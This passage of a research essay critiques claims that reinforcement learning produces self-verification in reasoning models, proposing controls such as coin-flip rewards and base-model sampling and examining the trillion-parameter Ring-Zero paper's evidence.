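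Mitchell's group gave visual puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and other models and asked them to state the rule behind each solution. When the models solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) warns against underestimating a model as much as overestimating it. For example, dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward until researchers realized that the container carrying it was distracting them.

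Most of this advice would also apply to a model whose training was unknown, but two examples in the *Position* draft concern what training causes. In one, Bodily and colleagues taught pigeons to match pictures, and found that the birds memorized the answers when there were 24 pictures but used a general rule when there were as many as 768. In the other, Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a tone that they heard before meals. Repeated feeding might make any dog salivate more, so a control dog gets the food without the tone. Coin-flip rewards are a similar control for a language model.

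The control recommended in the draft uses one dog and two tones, only one of which comes before food, because two dogs may differ to begin with. A developer could do something similar in a single training run by rewarding correct answers in algebra and rewarding answers at random in geometry. But if the model learned to check its work in algebra, it would probably do so in geometry too, so training separate copies of the model, one for each kind of reward, makes a cleaner comparison.

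### Controls for three common claims

No published standard brings the relevant controls together, so the table below draws on the experiments in the earlier sections. Its costs are rough estimates. "Sampling" means collecting answers from saved copies of the model without further training.

| Claim | Control | Rival explanation it removes | Result that would count against the claim | Rough cost |
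|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Count revisions per 1,000 tokens before and after training, using several prompt templates | Inheritance; a handicapped baseline | The base model revises as often | Sampling, and people to check some labels |
| Self-correction | Give both versions half-finished solutions with and without an error | Imitation of reflective phrases | Revisions rise equally after right and wrong steps | Sampling |
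| Self-correction | Count the wrong answers repaired and the right ones spoiled | Better first attempts | Only first answers improve | Sampling |
| Self-correction | Train copies with coin-flip rewards | Mere exposure to training | Revisions become as common and as well timed | Several training runs |
| Longer deliberation | Plot correct and wrong answers to the same questions separately, with the share cut off | Objective bias; token limits | Growth is mostly in wrong answers | Very little, if the developer kept the answers |
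| Longer deliberation | Cut the reasoning short at test time | Padding | Accuracy holds | Sampling |
| Longer deliberation | Change how the loss treats length | Objective bias | Answers stay short and accuracy rises as much | At least one training run |
| Insight | Sample the base model at least 1,000 times on each of a set of new problems, and check the reasoning | Inheritance; memorized or guessed answers | The base model already finds the same solution | Heavy sampling, and people to check reasoning |
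| Insight | Restart the model many times from just before the apparent insight, with and without it | A remark that accompanies success but doesn't cause it | Attempts succeed as often without it | Sampling |
| Insight | Train from base models with and without reasoning traces in their earlier data | Inheritance | The behavior appears only in the model that had the traces | A second base model and several runs |

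These controls have weakened some claims and supported others. Shao and colleagues got most of Qwen2.5-Math's improvement on MATH-500 with rewards assigned by coin flip. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's use of "wait" followed errors more selectively after training.

Seven of the ten controls need no new training, so any team that has kept its base and final models can run them. Together, they can show that the trained model corrects itself better than the base model did. Showing that rewarding correct answers caused the improvement requires a second training run, and preferably several.

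### A trillion-parameter test case

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied zero RL to a model with a trillion parameters. They reported in July that the model "spontaneously develops advanced cognitive behaviors", including self-verification. The training had four stages:

1. Starting from the base model, they rewarded correct answers and the required format. The loss added up the contributions of all the tokens without dividing by the answer's length, which they chose to encourage long answers. They also raised the token limit from 4,000 to 64,000 in steps.
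2. They collected the shortest correct answers, had the model remove anything it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. They call this self-distillation.
3. They resumed reinforcement learning, now dividing by each answer's length to stop the answers from growing.
4. They trained the model to work at three levels of effort, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

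On AIME 2026, the model scored 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the third stage. Each score is an average over 64 attempts, so there is little reason to doubt that the trained model is good at competition mathematics. But the results table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show how much of this ability came from the training.

Self-distillation also complicates the claim about self-verification. The researchers removed repetitive checks from the answers before fine-tuning on them, so how often the later versions check their work depends partly on that editing. Only the first stage can show what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

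Tang and colleagues ran their ablations on a related model with 104 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing power to run them on the larger one. Their paper covers the controls in the table unevenly:

| Control | In *Ring-Zero* |
|---|---|
| Revision counts before and after training | No |
| Half-finished solutions with and without an error | No |
| Answers repaired and spoiled | No |
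| Coin-flip rewards | No |
| Separate lengths for correct and wrong answers | No |
| Shorter reasoning at test time | Partly, through the three levels of effort |
| A different treatment of length in the loss | Yes, on the 104-billion-parameter model |
| At least 1,000 samples per problem | Yes, but with no reported check of the reasoning |
| Restarts from just before an apparent insight | No |
| Base models with and without reasoning traces | No |

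### Length inertia

On the smaller model, answers grew longer when the loss was not divided by answer length and stayed about the same length when it was. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the undivided loss as biased toward long answers, whereas Liu and colleagues had called the division the bias.

Tang and colleagues reason that a long correct answer produces a stronger training signal because it has more tokens. But a long wrong answer produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction for the same reason. According to Han and colleagues, the undivided loss lengthens answers only when the correct answers to a question tend to be longer than the wrong ones. The growth in answer length may therefore mean that longer reasoning was earning more reward. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately would help show whether it was.

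Scores at the three levels of effort suggest that length did help, up to a point. The final model's answers averaged 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens at the three levels, and it scored 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4% on AIME 2026. The first score is probably low partly because some answers hit the 4,000-token limit. The longer answers at the third level added only 0.6 points on this test, but 4.3 points on a harder competition.

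Tang and colleagues call unhelpful growth in answer length "length inertia". They found that answers to easy questions, which the model got right on its first try, kept getting longer during training. In another comparison, doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average length but barely raised the reward.

They explain inertia as a lazy shortcut, in which the model learns that more tokens bring more cumulative reward. This can't be quite right, because a correct answer earns the same reward at any length. Questions the model always gets right also produce almost no training signal, since every answer in the group scores the same. More likely, the model learned to write at length on harder questions and then did the same on easier ones.

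If the researchers drew the easy questions from each new batch, and harder ones joined the set as the model improved, some of the growth may not be inertia. Even so, the result with the doubled limit is hard to reconcile with a model that has learned to think as long as each problem requires.

A failed version of the format reward shows that a length curve can mislead. Answers quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the answers and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after finishing the problem.

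### Discovery and sharpening

Tang and colleagues also addressed the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions. They found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They interpret this as a "discovery" phase, in which the model finds new ways of reasoning, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which it uses them more reliably.

The early rise is interesting because Yue and colleagues saw no such rise in pass@256 on hard problems when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. But it could happen without any new behavior. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

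Tang and colleagues describe the new patterns as "dormant" in the pretrained model and say that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what pretraining supplied, which fits this reading. Early training also teaches a model to finish its answers in the required format, which can raise pass@1024 without any change in reasoning. The scores still show a two-phase pattern, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "discovery".

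### Five behaviors that emerged

The paper lists five emergent behaviors: human-like remarks, structured formatting, self-verification, parallel reasoning and "context anxiety". It supports each with examples, but gives no counts and no examples from the base model.

In the self-verification example, the model calculates how much liquid is in a partly filled cylindrical tank. It compares its result with a known formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an integral and confirms that it was right. The answer is correct, so the example shows checking but no correction. The model also writes that it is "looking up similar problems", but the paper describes no search tool, so at least part of the passage is imitation of what a person would write.

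The example of parallel reasoning is weaker. A bride steps toward a church for each red rose she receives and away for each white one, with ten of each in random order. The model's output begins with the reading that she enters if she gets ten steps ahead, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756, and ends with 10/11, the chance that she ever gets one step ahead. Tang and colleagues present this as several approaches converging on one answer, but the printed text shows two readings of the problem that have different answers. The model may have changed its interpretation in the omitted part.

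"Context anxiety" means giving up and guessing as the token limit approaches. In the example, the model counts triangles in a grid, mentions the time it has invested, and guesses 20, when the correct number is 110. Showing that the limit causes such guesses would require changing the limit and checking whether the guessing changes too.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up its human-like remarks, such as "brain fart" and "nailed it", from internet forums during pretraining. They do not consider the same explanation for self-verification, although people on forums also check their work. They also take headings such as "Step 1" as a sign of forward planning, but the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and such headings are common in textbooks.

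Tang and colleagues offer one comparison. They had to add a hand-designed reward to make the 104-billion-parameter model verify its work and structure its answers, while the trillion-parameter model did both without it. They conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary. But the comparison also means that rewarding correct answers alone was not enough on the smaller model. The larger model may have verified its work more often even before reinforcement learning, and we can't rule this out without a count from both base models.

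### What the base model had already learned

Tang and colleagues say they started from a model that "lacks initial reasoning capabilities" and rarely writes out its steps. Earlier models in the same family give reason to doubt this. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the earlier Ling 2.0 models went through a mid-training stage of 600 billion tokens that included worked reasoning. Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, added this material to "pre-activate" reasoning ability before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

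They also published scores for base models with and without the added reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the trillion-parameter model's score on MATH from 67.4% to 82.8%. The smallest model, with 16 billion parameters, went from 2.1% to 43.8% on AIME 2025. The largest gains came on tests that gave the model no solved examples, while scores on most of the mathematics tests that included examples changed little. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably to write out its reasoning unprompted, which Tang and colleagues later credit to reinforcement learning.

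Ring-Zero's base model is from the next generation. According to Hugging Face's *Ling 2.5 1T* page, the developers modified the Ling 2.0 design through further training and expanded the pretraining data from 20 trillion to 29 trillion tokens. The page doesn't say whether the worked reasoning carried over. It probably did, in which case inheritance from the base model explains the self-verification at least as well as the reward for correct answers does.

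Several of the paper's claims still hold. Zero RL can run stably at a trillion parameters, and the resulting model scores well. The larger model also learned faster, reaching 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with 71.7% for the smaller one after 5,200. But there was only one run of each, and differences between the base models other than size could partly explain the gap. The trained model sometimes checks its work, so "functional self-verification" would be a fair description, but the claim that this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning is still untested.

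### When a full control is out of reach

Most of the missing controls require only sampling, so developers could run them without repeating a frontier training run, which they can reasonably object to doing to settle a question about the word "wait". Tang and colleagues used 320 Nvidia H200 chips, and their paper gives neither the running time nor the cost. Counting revisions in eight answers to each of 500 questions requires 4,000 answers. The first 3,600 training steps would have required 115,200, even if each step used just 32, the smallest batch size in the paper. If the pass@1024 curve starts at the untrained model, the researchers had already generated more than 1,000 base-model answers per problem and could have searched those.

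A coin-flip run on the 104-billion-parameter model also looks feasible. Tang and colleagues made eight comparisons on that model, covering the learning rate, group size, choice of algorithm and other settings, and one more run would have added modestly to the compute they used. A developer can also start a short coin-flip run from a checkpoint saved just before the behavior becomes common. This can show whether the increase depends on rewarding correct answers, though not how the behavior first arose.

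For outsiders, the obstacle is that developers often withhold base models and data. The European Open Source AI Index lists the pretraining data for Ling-2.5-1T as undisclosed and found no training code. Related models can still provide some evidence, such as Ling-2.6-1T-base, a later base model on Hugging Face that the developers also built from Ling 2.0. If it often verifies its work, Ring-Zero's base model probably did too. If it doesn't, the inheritance explanation becomes less likely, though the two models' later training may differ. Developers who can't release a base model could publish a few thousand of its answers, or count how often reflective phrases appear in their training data.

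The third objection is that small models may behave differently from large ones. The Ling developers rely heavily on small models to design large ones. In what they call a wind tunnel, they train five models with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters and use the results to choose designs for models that take 100 times as much computation. They report predicting the final training loss to within 0.01. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a smooth trend in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in self-verification. In Ring-Zero, the smaller model needed an extra reward, which suggests that the trend in self-verification isn't smooth.

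Whether a result from a small model applies to a trillion-parameter one depends on what the experiment tests. The arithmetic of a loss function is the same at any size, so if researchers find a bias in it on a small model, they have good reason to look for it on a large one. Failing to find self-verification in a small model is much weaker evidence about a large one, because the ability may require a stronger model. Repeating a control at three or four sizes is more useful than running it at one, because if the difference between correct and random rewards holds steady as models grow, it is more likely to hold at the next size up.

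The Ling developers could run such an experiment more easily than most, because they have already made base models with and without the added reasoning at 16 billion, 103 billion and one trillion parameters. They could give both 16-billion-parameter versions the same zero RL and count how often each repairs its own mistakes. If only the version with the added reasoning improved, inheritance would become the leading explanation for Ring-Zero as well. If both improved equally, it would be much harder to argue that Ring-Zero's self-verification depended on worked examples in its mid-training data.
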